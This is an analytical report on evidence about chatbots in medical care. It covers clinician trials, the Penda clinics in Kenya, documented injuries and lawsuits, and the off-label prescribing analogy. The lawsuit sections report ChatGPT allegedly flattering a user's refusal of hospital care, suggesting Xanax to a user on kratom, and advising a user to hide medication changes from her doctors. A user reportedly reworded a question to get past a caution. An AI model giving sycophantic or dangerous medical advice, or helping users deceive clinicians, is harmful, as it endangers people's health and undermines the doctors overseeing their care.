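*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial conducted in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had six cases, with optional advice from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for physicians whose advice was unaltered. NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong* reports that about 70% of participants chose to consult the chatbot. Doctors would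 normally encounter errors in far fewer than half of cases, so the trial measures how they respond to bad advice, not how often they receive it.

Citations can make the problem worse. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested CORA, a research system that ran on Meta's Llama 4 Scout and cited medical sources for its answers. Forty-six dermatology physicians answered questions, then saw CORA's answers and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

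When physicians had been right and CORA wrong, they switched to the wrong answer in 15 of 23 cases if they thought one of CORA's citations supported its answer, and in two of 25 if they judged that none did. These numbers are small, but the difference is large, and it weakens the common advice to trust a chatbot once you have looked at its sources.

Experience only partly protects against wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion* reviews an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers had scripted the suggestions, and no chatbot was involved.

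Doctors in real clinics may behave differently. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial with real patients in which a chatbot called PreA assisted before specialist consultations. The specialists' notes did not differ detectably from those of colleagues without it, so they were evidently not copying its assessments and may not have been using them much.

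### The Penda clinics in Kenya

The best field evidence comes from Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi. Clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete an internship, treat most patients. Penda built AI Consult, a tool that ran in the background of the electronic medical record and sent each stage of the visit to a general model for review. The tool showed green for no concerns, yellow for advice, and red for a warning that the clinician had to acknowledge before going on.

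Penda and OpenAI studied AI Consult together in 2025, when it ran on GPT-4o. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Independent physicians who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

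*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) later reported a randomised trial of an almost identical tool. The trial assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Reviewers again preferred the diagnoses and treatment plans of the officers who had the tool, but treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of their patients, compared with 2.0% in the other group.

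Michigan Public (2026) reported the same result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures. That figure comes from the odds ratio of 0.77 that Agweyu and colleagues calculated after adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians. Its confidence interval, 0.55 to 1.08, is compatible with a useful benefit or with none. According to Michigan Public, failures are so rare in primary care that a trial would need about 139,000 people to settle the question.

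The officers showed little sign of automation bias. An expert panel rated about 92% of 1,000 red-alert messages as safe and appropriate, or mostly so, but the officers followed the advice in full only 19.5% of the time and ignored it 23.2% of the time. The panel considered most of the officers' responses to the alerts unjustified.

Penda's results don't transfer directly to a doctor with ChatGPT on her phone. AI Consult checked every visit automatically, and its instructions included Kenyan guidelines. Penda's earlier version was closer to an ordinary chatbot, because clinicians had to press a button to ask for feedback. They used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice.

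### Compared with a search, a visit or no care

In the Oxford trial, the chatbots of 2024 were no better than a web search, the nearest alternative for patients. People using their own judgement don't do well either. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* cites studies in which laypeople chose the right level of care between 47% and 62% of the time, though on different cases. In the small comparison in *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, ChatGPT and Gemini sent all five emergency cases to hospital, while NHS 111, the NHS's online symptom checker, sent four and offered a nurse's call for the fifth. The case descriptions were already complete, so the comparison is better evidence about the models than about patients who use them.

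A doctor's visit is a better standard, but doctors make mistakes too. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared models with physicians on about 150 primary care cases. For choosing tests and other diagnostic steps, Anthropic's Opus scored 90.3 out of 100, OpenAI's GPT 80.5, Google's Gemini 72.1 and the physicians 66.9. Graders judged 20.7% of the physicians' answers poor or very poor, compared with 4.7% for Opus. Such a test leaves out the doctor's ability to examine the patient and ask about things the patient didn't mention. The doctor may have little time to do this, though, as the median consultation at Penda lasted 11 minutes.

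For some people the alternative is no care at all. Wu and colleagues calculated that doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of their cases, which was worse than following the advice of any model they tested. But these were cases in which a doctor had already asked a specialist for help. Most people who ask a chatbot about a sore throat would recover without advice.

Chatbots probably bring clinicians a modest net benefit. Most trials show better decisions on paper, including the newest, which tested a 2026 model. The Penda trial found no sign of harm to patients, although it was too small to detect rare injuries. The benefit shrinks or reverses when the chatbot is wrong and the clinician doesn't notice. It remains unproven that patients recover better.

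The net effect on patients who use a chatbot by themselves is unknown, because the trials measured choices in invented scenarios and did not follow anyone's health. Current models give much better answers than those in the Oxford trial, but that helps only if people describe their symptoms well and act on the reply. A chatbot is likely to help someone who is ill and has no access to a clinician. The greatest risk is to people who would otherwise have sought care, such as those in the Gallup survey who had skipped a visit because of an AI's answer.

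## What harm has been documented, and how firmly?

Doctors have published at least two cases in which they link a patient's poisoning or late treatment to ChatGPT. Users or their families have also brought at least four lawsuits against OpenAI over medical advice, and two of the users involved died. The evidence makes it likely that a chatbot can contribute to serious harm, but it is incomplete in every case and doesn't show how often such harm happens. In all six cases, members of the public were using ChatGPT on their own.

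### Grading the evidence

Anyone who blames a chatbot for an injury has to establish what it wrote, what the user did because of it, and whether that caused the injury. Treating doctors are the best witnesses to the injury because they examined the patient and ran the tests, but they usually have only the patient's word for what was said in the chat. A chat log shows what the chatbot wrote, but not whether the user acted on it or what happened in the user's body.

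A legal complaint is weaker evidence than either, because lawyers write it to set out what their client hopes to prove and choose the passages that help their case. But some complaints reproduce screenshots and hospital notes, which deserve more weight than a client's recollection.

| Person | Harm | Evidence of what ChatGPT wrote | Evidence of the medical cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 60 | Bromide poisoning | No log; doctors later got a similar answer | Treating doctors, with a blood test |
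| Patient in Switzerland | Late diagnosis of a transient ischaemic attack | Treating doctors' account | Treating doctors |
| Sam Nelson, 19 | Fatal overdose | Logs that his mother gave to reporters; screenshots in the complaint | Complaint |
| Scott Winters, 55 | Blood clots in both lungs | Chats in the complaint | Hospital notes quoted in the complaint |
| Bowen Wan, 31 | Fatal seizure | Chats quoted in the press | Complaint |
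| David Rosenthal, 39 | Mental health crisis and hospital stay | Complaint | Complaint |

### Two cases published by doctors

Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk (2025), in *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence*, describe a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to escape, and the hospital detained him. His blood chloride appeared far too high, but the reading was false because the laboratory's usual method counts bromide as chloride. A dedicated test found 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 230 times the top of the normal range.

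A man had read that table salt (sodium chloride) was bad for him and decided to cut chloride out of his diet as an experiment. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced salt with sodium bromide bought online and ate it for three months. Bromide was once common in sedatives, and doctors in the early twentieth century often saw the poisoning it causes, known as bromism. He recovered over three weeks in hospital.

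The medical evidence is about as good as a single case can provide, since the doctors measured the bromide and the patient got better when he stopped taking it. The evidence of ChatGPT's role is weaker, because the doctors never saw the conversation and could only infer from the dates that he had used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. When they asked GPT-3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide. It added that context mattered, but gave no specific health warning and didn't ask why they wanted to know.

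The doctors suspect that the answer the man read was about other uses of bromide, such as cleaning. If so, ChatGPT may have answered a chemistry question correctly, and he wrongly applied the answer to food. He had studied nutrition at college, distilled his own water and followed a diet so restrictive that he lacked several vitamins, so he might have tried bromide without a chatbot. Still, the doctors point out that a medical expert would have been very unlikely to mention it to someone who wanted a salt substitute.

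Press coverage made the case sound more certain than this. *Bromine and Bromism* (Psychiatric Times, 2025) criticises a New York Post headline about "dangerous ChatGPT advice" for sensationalising a less dramatic article. OpenAI responded to Live Science (*Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*) by pointing to its terms, which disclaim diagnosis and treatment and tell users not to rely on output as their sole source. It also said it was training its products to prompt people to seek professional advice.

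The other published case concerns a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of the blood supply to part of the brain. The symptoms pass, but a full stroke can follow, so the patient needs treatment quickly. In *Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT*, Saenger, Hunger and colleagues (2024) describe a patient who relied on ChatGPT's wrong diagnosis of the symptoms and got treatment significantly later as a result.

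The treating doctors could confirm the diagnosis and the delay. It is harder to know whether ChatGPT caused the delay, as their title says, because that depends on what the patient would have done without it. People whose symptoms have gone away often wait before seeing a doctor, and did so long before chatbots existed. The doctors document lost time and the danger it created, which is less serious than a lasting injury.

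### Sam Nelson

Sam Nelson, a psychology student in California, died of an overdose on 31 May 2025. His mother gave his ChatGPT logs to the news site SFGATE, which reported on them before she and his stepfather sued OpenAI on 12 May 2026. The evidence of what ChatGPT wrote is therefore stronger than if it came only from the complaint.

In November 2023, Nelson asked ChatGPT how much kratom, a plant-based supplement that people take as a painkiller, would give him a strong high, saying he didn't want to overdose. ChatGPT refused to answer and told him to see a health professional. The complaint, summarised by PPC Land (2026), alleges that such refusals ended after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and that by the following spring ChatGPT was tailoring drug advice to his weight and tolerance.

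On the morning he died, Nelson had taken a large amount of kratom and felt sick. According to the complaint, ChatGPT recommended a dose of Xanax, a prescription sedative, for the nausea and called this one of his "best moves right now". Earlier in the conversation, it had written that mixing sedatives to reach a drowsy high is "how people stop breathing". When he developed blurred vision and hiccups, which can be a sign of shallow breathing, it allegedly offered more troubleshooting without telling him to get medical help. His mother found him that afternoon. The complaint attributes his death to the combination of alcohol, Xanax and kratom.

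The logs cannot show how much of this he would have done anyway. He had asked ChatGPT about mixing drugs for well over a year. WHMI reports that when ChatGPT cautioned him against combining cannabis with a high dose of Xanax, he changed "high dose" to "moderate amount" and asked again. He had recently told his mother that he was addicted to drugs and alcohol, and she had taken him to a clinic the day before he died. The fatal mixture also contained alcohol, but the quoted advice covered only the other two drugs.

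The case that ChatGPT contributed to the death depends largely on who first suggested Xanax that morning. In Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*, the family's lawyers say ChatGPT recommended a dosage unprompted. If they are right, that recommendation is the strongest evidence, because it named one of the drugs that killed the parents' son. If he had already decided to take Xanax, ChatGPT's main failure was failing to warn him against it or tell him to go to hospital.

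Nelson's case is on the border of clinical use. Most of his questions were about getting high, which is not treatment. But the last exchange, which matters most to the claim, was about how to treat one person's nausea, and that fits the definition.

OpenAI called the death heartbreaking. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *Their son died of a drug overdose after consulting ChatGPT*, it said that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care and that it had since strengthened its safeguards with clinicians' help. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* quotes the company as saying that "these interactions took place on an earlier version" that is no longer available, so OpenAI seems to accept that the conversations happened.

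### Scott Winters

Scott Winters, a Florida pastor, alleges that ChatGPT persuaded him to stay in a recliner for weeks until blood clots in his lungs nearly killed him. His complaint, Tech Justice Law's *Scott Winters v. OpenAI, Inc*, is unusually informative because it quotes from hospital staff notes and a year of chats, though his lawyers chose the extracts.

Winters had been ill since 2022 and felt that doctors dismissed his symptoms. He started using ChatGPT in June 2024. When he asked about numbness in his thigh that October, it told him when to seek medical attention and advised him to consult a healthcare provider. His lawyers allege that such advice became rarer as his conversations grew longer and more personal.

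On 8 June 2025, he became so dizzy during a sermon that he had to stop. Paramedics examined him and said he appeared stable. ChatGPT diagnosed dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as heart rate and blood pressure, and reassured him that he was right to stay reclined. It told him he was already doing "90%" of what a specialist clinic would recommend. When he mentioned that people at his church thought he was crazy not to go to hospital, it praised his choice as "incredibly brave".

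Hours before the emergency, Winters asked ChatGPT about tenderness in his groin, and it called this "not something dangerous". The tenderness could have been a warning sign, because clots that reach the lungs often start in the veins of the leg or pelvis. On the morning of 13 July, he rang 911 with chest pain and shortness of breath, and the hospital found massive clots in both lungs. One doctor rejected the diagnosis of dysautonomia and noted that Winters had got it from the internet.

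The hospital doctors concluded that the clots had developed because he wasn't moving, but they thought a series of smaller clots might have caused his earlier symptoms at home. ChatGPT's advice to rest caused the harm if the clots came from sitting in the recliner, though he was often too dizzy to walk anyway. If small clots were already making him dizzy, ChatGPT's mistake was to attribute the dizziness to something else, and the paramedics had missed the clots too.

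Winters's claim that ChatGPT discouraged him from going to hospital holds up on either account if he would otherwise have gone, because doctors could probably have treated him earlier. His wife is a nurse, and the complaint describes relatives and church members urging him to get help. ChatGPT may have been the deciding factor, or it may have encouraged a man who had already lost faith in doctors to do what he preferred.

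CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reports that the man sued on 22 July 2026. According to the article, OpenAI says the chatbot is not intended to replace medical professionals.

### Bowen Wan and David Rosenthal

Bowen Wan, a software engineer in Seattle, had had epilepsy since she was young. By 2025, she was exchanging more than 1,500 messages a week with ChatGPT, in Chinese, and told it she saw it as a friend. *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) draws on the complaint and New York Times reporting.

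She asked whether they could cut her pills "without telling the doctor", and ChatGPT replied that she could "absolutely do that". It claimed that some doctors tolerated "self-initiated dosage adjustment", a term that several medical professionals told the Times they had never heard. The exchange seems to have been about an antidepressant, so it is better evidence of how ChatGPT responded to such requests than of what caused her death.

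The parents of an Amazon engineer with epilepsy sued OpenAI on 27 October 2026. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering her lamotrigine, which prevents seizures, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. She went from 400 milligrams a day to none and died in February 2026. Her parents also allege that ChatGPT advised her to hide the changes from her doctors, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Sued By Parents Of Amazon Engineer With Epilepsy Who Died*. If the logs contain this advice, it would be especially damaging, because her doctors were the people most likely to stop the taper.

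Stopping an epilepsy drug can bring on seizures, so the family's explanation is medically plausible. But Wan's epilepsy had been getting worse since about 2021, and at one point she was having seizures almost every day despite treatment. People with frequent seizures have a higher risk of sudden death even when they take their medication. She had also lost her job in late 2025. Comparing her seizures before and during the taper would help separate these causes. No court has tested the claim (EconoTimes, *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug*, 2026). OpenAI would presumably reply, as it did to Nelson's parents, that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care.

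The evidence is thinnest in David Rosenthal's suit, described in CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (October 2026). Rosenthal, from Washington state, alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medications, gave him dosage instructions and reassured him when he ignored his doctor. He went into hospital with mental health problems in 2025, soon after he began consulting it. The timing alone is weak evidence that ChatGPT harmed him, because people tend to ask about psychiatric drugs when they are already getting worse. His medical records and chat logs would show whether he was deteriorating before he asked, and whether he took what ChatGPT suggested. The company's general position that ChatGPT doesn't replace professionals would apply to his case too.

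Tech Justice Law and the Social Media Victims Law Center represent both Winters and Nelson's parents. Like other plaintiffs' lawyers, they look for cases that show chatbots at their worst. All four suits are against OpenAI, but this doesn't show that ChatGPT is more dangerous than Gemini or Claude, because ChatGPT probably has far more users asking about their health.

### Harm through clinicians

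None of these people was harmed by a doctor who consulted a chatbot. That offers little reassurance, because the Pakistani trial showed that a chatbot's errors can mislead doctors, and the resulting harm would be much harder to detect.

Suppose a doctor asks ChatGPT on her own phone for a child's antibiotic dose, gets one that is too high and prescribes it. The medical record contains the prescription but not the chat. The hospital has no log because the account is hers, and the child's parents don't know that she asked. If the child is injured, investigators will want to know whether the dose was reasonable, which they can judge without learning where it came from. The doctor has little reason to volunteer that she broke OpenAI's terms, and perhaps her employer's rules, so the case looks like an ordinary prescribing error.

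The institutions that might notice a pattern of harm all have trouble detecting a chatbot's role in it. A coroner can establish that a patient died of an overdose, but will learn about the chatbot only if somebody mentions it. Licensing boards act mostly on complaints, and patients can't complain about a chatbot they don't know was used. A malpractice claim names the doctor or the hospital, and many claims end in confidential settlements. ECRI, the patient-safety organisation, publishes lists of health technology hazards, but these rank risks and don't count injuries.

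When patients use chatbots themselves, the conversations are stored in their own accounts, where they or their families can find them. Nelson's mother could read months of his conversations after he died. Clinicians' chatbot use is harder for patients and families to trace, and this alone could explain why the known cases come from patients' own use, even if clinicians' use causes just as much harm. Official tools are easier to trace than shadow AI because a hospital can log each suggestion beside the patient's record, as Penda's system in Kenya could.

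### Why nobody can calculate a rate

No one can calculate a rate of harm, because there is no count of injuries, no count of uses, and no way to tell what would have happened without the chatbot.

Nobody has to report injuries caused by general-purpose chatbots. In the United States, drug and device manufacturers must tell the FDA about serious harm that their products may have caused, but this duty doesn't cover these chatbots because they are sold as neither drugs nor devices. A doctor who treats someone harmed by a chatbot's mistake can write up the case for a journal, but few have the time, and editors prefer striking cases. A case of bromism (bromide poisoning), for example, was probably easier to publish than a week's delay in treating a chest infection would be.

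Public incident lists add little independent evidence. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) compiles its incident monitor from news articles. OECD's *California Teen Dies After ChatGPT Provides Drug Advice* (2026) classifies Nelson's death as an AI incident to which ChatGPT's advice "directly contributed". His parents have to prove that claim, and the monitor labels part of its analysis as AI-generated. The AI Incident Database's entry on the bromism case reprints the doctors' article. Several reports about Nelson also rely on the same logs, so they are not independent evidence.

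The number of uses is almost as uncertain. The closest figure is a rough estimate that 23 million American adults ask a chatbot about symptoms each month. Dividing the six cases by that number would give a tiny but meaningless rate, because the six include only cases that somebody noticed and made public.

With so many users, some deaths will follow a chat by coincidence. About three million Americans die every year. If the 23 million die at the average adult rate, roughly 20,000 of them will die within a month of asking, even if chatbots have no effect. The true figure could be lower because chatbot users are younger than average, or higher because ill people have more reason to ask. Either way, a death soon after a chat is very weak evidence that the chatbot caused it, and hundreds of deaths that chatbots did cause could go unnoticed among the others.

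No one records the care that people avoid or gain because of a chatbot, either. Nobody checked which of the people in the Gallup survey who had skipped a visit later became seriously ill. Benefits also go unrecorded. If ChatGPT prompts a woman having a stroke to get to hospital in time, she has no reason to sue, and her doctors may never hear why she came.

The information that could settle this is split between organisations. OpenAI has the conversations but rarely learns what happened to the person, and hospitals that know what happened don't know what the chatbot wrote. Chats can be extracted on a large scale, since a court in a copyright case ordered OpenAI in November 2025 to hand over 20 million anonymised conversations, as PPC Land notes. But researchers can't match anonymised conversations to medical records, so a proper study would need patients who agree to share both.

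## What does off-label prescribing teach about chatbots?

Doctors in the United States are free to prescribe drugs beyond their approved purposes, and roughly a fifth to a quarter of prescriptions are off-label. Much of this prescribing has little evidence behind it, and patients seem to have more side effects when the evidence is weak. The comparison with chatbots works fairly well when a doctor asks ChatGPT about a patient, but mostly fails when the patient asks it herself.

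### How the drug rules work

In *Communications From Firms to Health Care Providers Regarding Scientific Information* (2025), a guidance document for manufacturers, the FDA explains why it reviews each use of a drug separately. Evidence that a product is safe and effective for one use does not guarantee that it will be safe or effective for another. In an untested use, a drug may cause side effects without enough benefit to justify them. It may also fail and delay a treatment that works.

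Doctors, whom the states regulate, may still prescribe drugs off-label. The Congressional Research Service gives several reasons they might. Manufacturers may test a drug only in adults, which leaves pediatricians to work out how to use it in children. A doctor may prefer a cheap drug that isn't approved for a condition to an expensive one that is. Adding a use to the label takes trials that the manufacturer may not think worth paying for, so labels can lag behind good practice.

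In cancer care, drug labels can lag far behind accepted practice. The Congressional Research Service cites a study of 43 cancer drugs and their 451 uses listed as acceptable in a reference work that Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, consults. Of those uses, 56% were off-label, and the researchers considered 91% of the off-label ones well accepted.

### How common it is and what happens to patients

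The best-known figures come from *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford, 2006), which compared the diagnoses for which American doctors prescribed 160 common drugs in 2001 with the drugs' FDA-approved uses. About 150 million uses, or 21% of the total, were off-label. For gabapentin, approved for epilepsy and for nerve pain after shingles, the share was 83%.

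Of the off-label uses, 73% had little or no scientific support. The standard for support was fairly low, since both controlled trials and observation in clinical settings could count, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Newer estimates depend heavily on the method. *Prevalence and relationship with health of off-label and contraindicated drug use* (Blankart and Lichtenberg, 2025) analysed 1.6 million US prescriptions from 2016 to 2021. It classed 25% as off-label when the drug's approved uses could match any condition the patient had, and 44% when they had to match the condition linked to that prescription. The broader test misses some off-label use, such as gabapentin taken for hot flushes by a woman who also has epilepsy, because the FDA has approved the drug for epilepsy but not for hot flushes. Both figures rely on what households told interviewers, so neither is exact,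 and neither shows that off-label prescribing has risen since 2001.

Off-label prescribing is more common for patients whom drug trials often leave out. *Analysis of off-label drug use and its influencing factors in pediatric patients* cites a 2024 estimate that 46% of children in hospital worldwide receive off-label prescriptions.

The main study of harm from off-label prescribing is *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events in an Adult Population* (Eguale, Buckeridge and colleagues, 2016). It followed 46,021 primary care patients in Quebec who received 151,305 new prescriptions between 2005 and 2009. According to HMP Global Learning Network, 11.8% of the prescriptions were off-label, and 80.9% of those lacked strong evidence.

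| Type of use | Adverse events per 10,000 person-months | Adjusted risk compared with on-label use (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| On-label | 12.5 | 1 |
| All off-label | 19.7 | 1.44 (1.30 to 1.60) |
| Off-label without strong evidence | 21.7 | 1.54 (1.37 to 1.72) |
| Off-label with strong evidence | Not given in the abstract | 1.10 (0.88 to 1.38) |

The absolute difference is small. If off-label use caused all of it, there would be about one extra adverse event for every 116 years of off-label treatment. The excess was concentrated in uses without strong evidence. Uses with strong evidence carried about the same risk as on-label use, although the confidence interval includes an increase of up to 38%.

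Off-label use may not have caused the whole difference. In The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Off-label prescribing linked with higher rates of adverse drug events*, the commentator Dreischulte points out that patients who get off-label drugs are likely to be more vulnerable already. Manufacturers may have kept such patients out of their trials for that reason, which would also explain why the evidence for treating them is weak. The statistical adjustment probably removed only part of this effect.

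A doctor may prescribe a drug off-label without knowing it, although off-label prescribing is meant to rest on her judgment that an unapproved use suits the patient. American Medical News (2009) reported a national survey in which physicians correctly identified whether the FDA had approved a drug for a given use only about half the time, roughly as often as they would have by guessing. A doctor who has never read OpenAI's terms is in much the same position when she asks ChatGPT for a diagnosis.

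### What the maker may say

Doctors may prescribe off-label, but drug companies may not freely encourage them to. The ban is indirect, as Judge Chin explains in *United States v. Caronia* (2012). Federal law makes it a crime to sell a "misbranded" drug, which includes one whose labelling lacks adequate directions for its intended use. A company's sales talk is evidence of what it intends. If it promotes a sleep drug for chronic pain, the government can argue that pain is now an intended use and that the drug is misbranded because its label has no directions for treating pain. In 2012, GlaxoSmithKline agreed to plead guilty and pay $3 billion in a case that covered off-label promotion and its failure to report safety data.

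Alfred Caronia was a sales representative for Xyrem, a powerful sedative that the FDA had approved for some patients with narcolepsy. In 2005, a doctor cooperating with the government recorded him agreeing that Xyrem could be used for muscle disorders and chronic pain. Caronia also called it "a very safe drug", although its label carried the FDA's most serious type of warning. His employer and a doctor it paid to give talks about Xyrem pleaded guilty, but Caronia went to trial and a jury convicted him of conspiracy.

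The federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont overturned a pharmaceutical representative's misbranding conviction, with one judge dissenting. The court held that the government cannot prosecute manufacturers and their representatives for promoting the lawful off-label use of an approved drug (Holland & Knight, *Second Circuit Vacates Misbranding Conviction for Pharmaceutical Representative on First Amendment Grounds*, 2012).

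The ruling is narrow. Bexis (2012), on a blog for drug companies' defence lawyers, warned that it had not made truthful off-label promotion legal, because the court had reversed one man's conviction and had not ordered the FDA to stop anything. Engelmayer, a federal trial judge, later described Caronia's conduct as purely truthful and non-misleading speech, so the ruling does not protect a company that misleads doctors. It also applies only to drugs the FDA has approved for some use, as Justia's *United States v. Caronia* (2012) notes.

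Under the FDA's 2025 guidance, companies may send doctors published studies, treatment guidelines and textbook chapters about unapproved uses, if the science is sound and the company adds the disclosures the FDA recommends. The FDA would not treat this alone, or a company's mere knowledge that doctors prescribe its drug off-label, as proof that the company intends the unapproved use. The guidance covers only what companies tell health professionals, so it does not permit them to send the same material to patients. In March 2026, the FDA's website still marked the guidance as not for current implementation, pending a decision by the White House budget office.

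Chatbots can themselves recommend off-label uses of drugs. In *Guardrails for avoiding harmful medical product recommendations and off-label promotion*, Lopez-Martinez (2024) asked Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that newer ones have since replaced, 14,300 software-generated questions about 35 drugs with known off-label uses. His software flagged 15.4% of the answers as recommending an off-label use, and a check of 2,000 answers suggested that about 86% of its flags were right.

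Lopez-Martinez considers this promotion and wants developers to block it. But the FDA's guidance is aimed at firms legally responsible for a product's labelling and anyone speaking for them, and Anthropic doesn't make or sell any of the drugs. Some of the advice was also sound. One flagged use was the antidepressant citalopram for panic disorder, a well-established treatment. A chatbot that stuck strictly to FDA labels would give worse answers about cancer than a good oncologist.

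### Malpractice and the duty to warn

A patient who sues her doctor over an off-label prescription has to prove negligence in the ordinary way. American courts generally treat the label as one piece of evidence, alongside expert testimony, about what a careful doctor would have done. The federal drug act doesn't make doctors liable for off-label use (Medical Xpress, 2012).

Off-label use can even help the doctor's defence. Chin quotes an FDA document acknowledging that an off-label treatment may be the medically recognised standard of care. In such a case, a doctor who kept to the label might be careless. In Relias Media's *Off-label use ruling might help sued docs*, Joseph McMenamin, a physician and lawyer, suggests that defendants tell jurors that Medicare pays for off-label drugs. According to Medical Xpress, as of 2012 no court had required doctors to tell patients that a drug was off-label.

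The manufacturer's liability depends largely on the learned intermediary rule. In most American states, the maker of a prescription drug meets its duty to warn by giving the doctor an adequate warning, and the doctor then decides what the patient needs to hear. The patient can sue the company if it hid a risk from the doctor, but if the company disclosed the risk and the doctor ignored it, the patient's claim is against the doctor.

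The rule assumes that the doctor knows the patient, understands the warning and controls access to the drug. Courts have sometimes made exceptions when those assumptions fail. New Jersey's highest court, for example, declined to give manufacturers the full benefit of the rule when they advertise a drug directly to patients.

### Testing the comparison

| | Drug prescribed off-label | Chatbot consulted by a doctor | Chatbot consulted by a patient |
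|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator's review | Approved for at least one use | No medical use cleared | No medical use cleared |
| Who judges the untested use | Doctor | Doctor | Patient |
| Same product next year | Yes | Often not | Often not |
| Maker's warning | Doses, interactions, known risks | General disclaimer | General disclaimer |
| What the maker can see | Little about each prescription | The conversation | The conversation |

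The comparison is strongest for a doctor who uses a chatbot knowingly and checks what it tells her. The FDA's reason for approving one use at a time also applies to chatbots. In Mount Sinai's test, ChatGPT Health recognised every stroke and torn aorta, but it usually underestimated a severe asthma attack. A doctor who has seen it do well on one kind of problem therefore still knows little about how well it will do on another.

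A chatbot is in one way safer than an off-label drug, because the doctor can check its answer before anyone acts on it, whereas she finds out what a drug does to a patient only after the patient has taken it. This advantage depends on her checking, and the physicians in the Pakistani trial often failed to catch planted errors even after 20 hours of training.

A drug's label still helps a doctor who prescribes the drug off-label, for example with doses for patients with weak kidneys, but OpenAI's blanket disclaimer doesn't describe where ChatGPT tends to go wrong. A warning that ChatGPT often leaves out follow-up advice would be far more useful. If a developer wanted the protection that the learned intermediary rule gives drug makers, it would be reasonable to expect such warnings in return.

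The ban on off-label promotion separates a drug's approved uses from its other uses, so it also does not cover chatbots, which have no approved medical use. A company could not lawfully sell an unapproved drug for treatment at all, which makes the paradox that Chua and colleagues describe more pronounced. Whether a chatbot company's marketing outweighs its disclaimer depends on the legal test of intended use.

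Chatbots also change over time. Gabapentin, by contrast, is the same molecule it was in 2001, so each new study adds to what doctors know about it, and a poorly supported use can become a well-supported one. The models in the Oxford trial were out of date when the results appeared. Newer models are usually better, so old results may understate how well current ones perform. But Sam Nelson's parents allege that ChatGPT became less cautious about drugs after an update, and a doctor can't easily notice such a change. A hospital can reduce the problem by staying on one version and testing each replacement.

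A patient who consults a chatbot herself deals directly with the developer, with no learned intermediary between them. The reasoning behind the New Jersey exception seems to fit this case better than the learned intermediary rule does.

The developer also has much more information than a drug maker. A manufacturer seldom knows why a doctor wrote a particular prescription. Eguale and colleagues could compare off-label with on-label use only because the Quebec clinics' electronic records had fields for each treatment's reason and outcome. The reason for a chatbot consultation is usually in the conversation, and the developer receives it before its model answers.

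This weakens the case for applying the FDA's rule on mere knowledge to chatbots. The rule makes sense for a company that cannot intervene once its tablets reach the pharmacy. Developers could object that storing a conversation is different from knowing what is in it. Nobody at OpenAI reads every health question, and most users would not want anyone to. But software could still pick out medical questions as they arrive, and a drug company has no similar opportunity.

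Conversation logs could also help researchers learn which uses are safe. *Patient-reported Outcomes as a Source of Evidence in Off-Label Prescribing* points out that one doctor sees too few cases to tell a drug's effect from natural recovery. Researchers therefore look for ways to pool many patients' experience. Drug regulators already collect reports of harm, and according to *Off-Label Medication*, the European database contained 820 serious adverse events linked to off-label use between 2001 and 2004, 130 of them fatal. To use chat logs in the same way, researchers would first have to link them to outcomes like these.

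### Applying the off-label criteria to one consultation

Published criteria for when off-label use is justified overlap a good deal. *Off-label prescribing for allergic diseases in children* lists the clinical indication, the alternatives, the balance of risk and benefit, and informed consent, but notes that clinicians have no explicit guide for judging a case. The FDA suggests that patients ask which studies support the use and whether an approved treatment would work as well. Medicare accepts an off-label use only if a recognised reference work or peer-reviewed evidence supports it.

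China put similar conditions into its 2021 Physician Law, including evidence for the use and the patient's consent. *Off-label drug use in China after the Physician Law (2021)* reports that the share of off-label prescribing without sufficient evidence fell from 30% to 9% among inpatients in one hospital's obstetrics department between early 2021 and early 2022. A comparison of two periods in one department can't show that the law caused the drop, but legally binding criteria may well change what doctors do.

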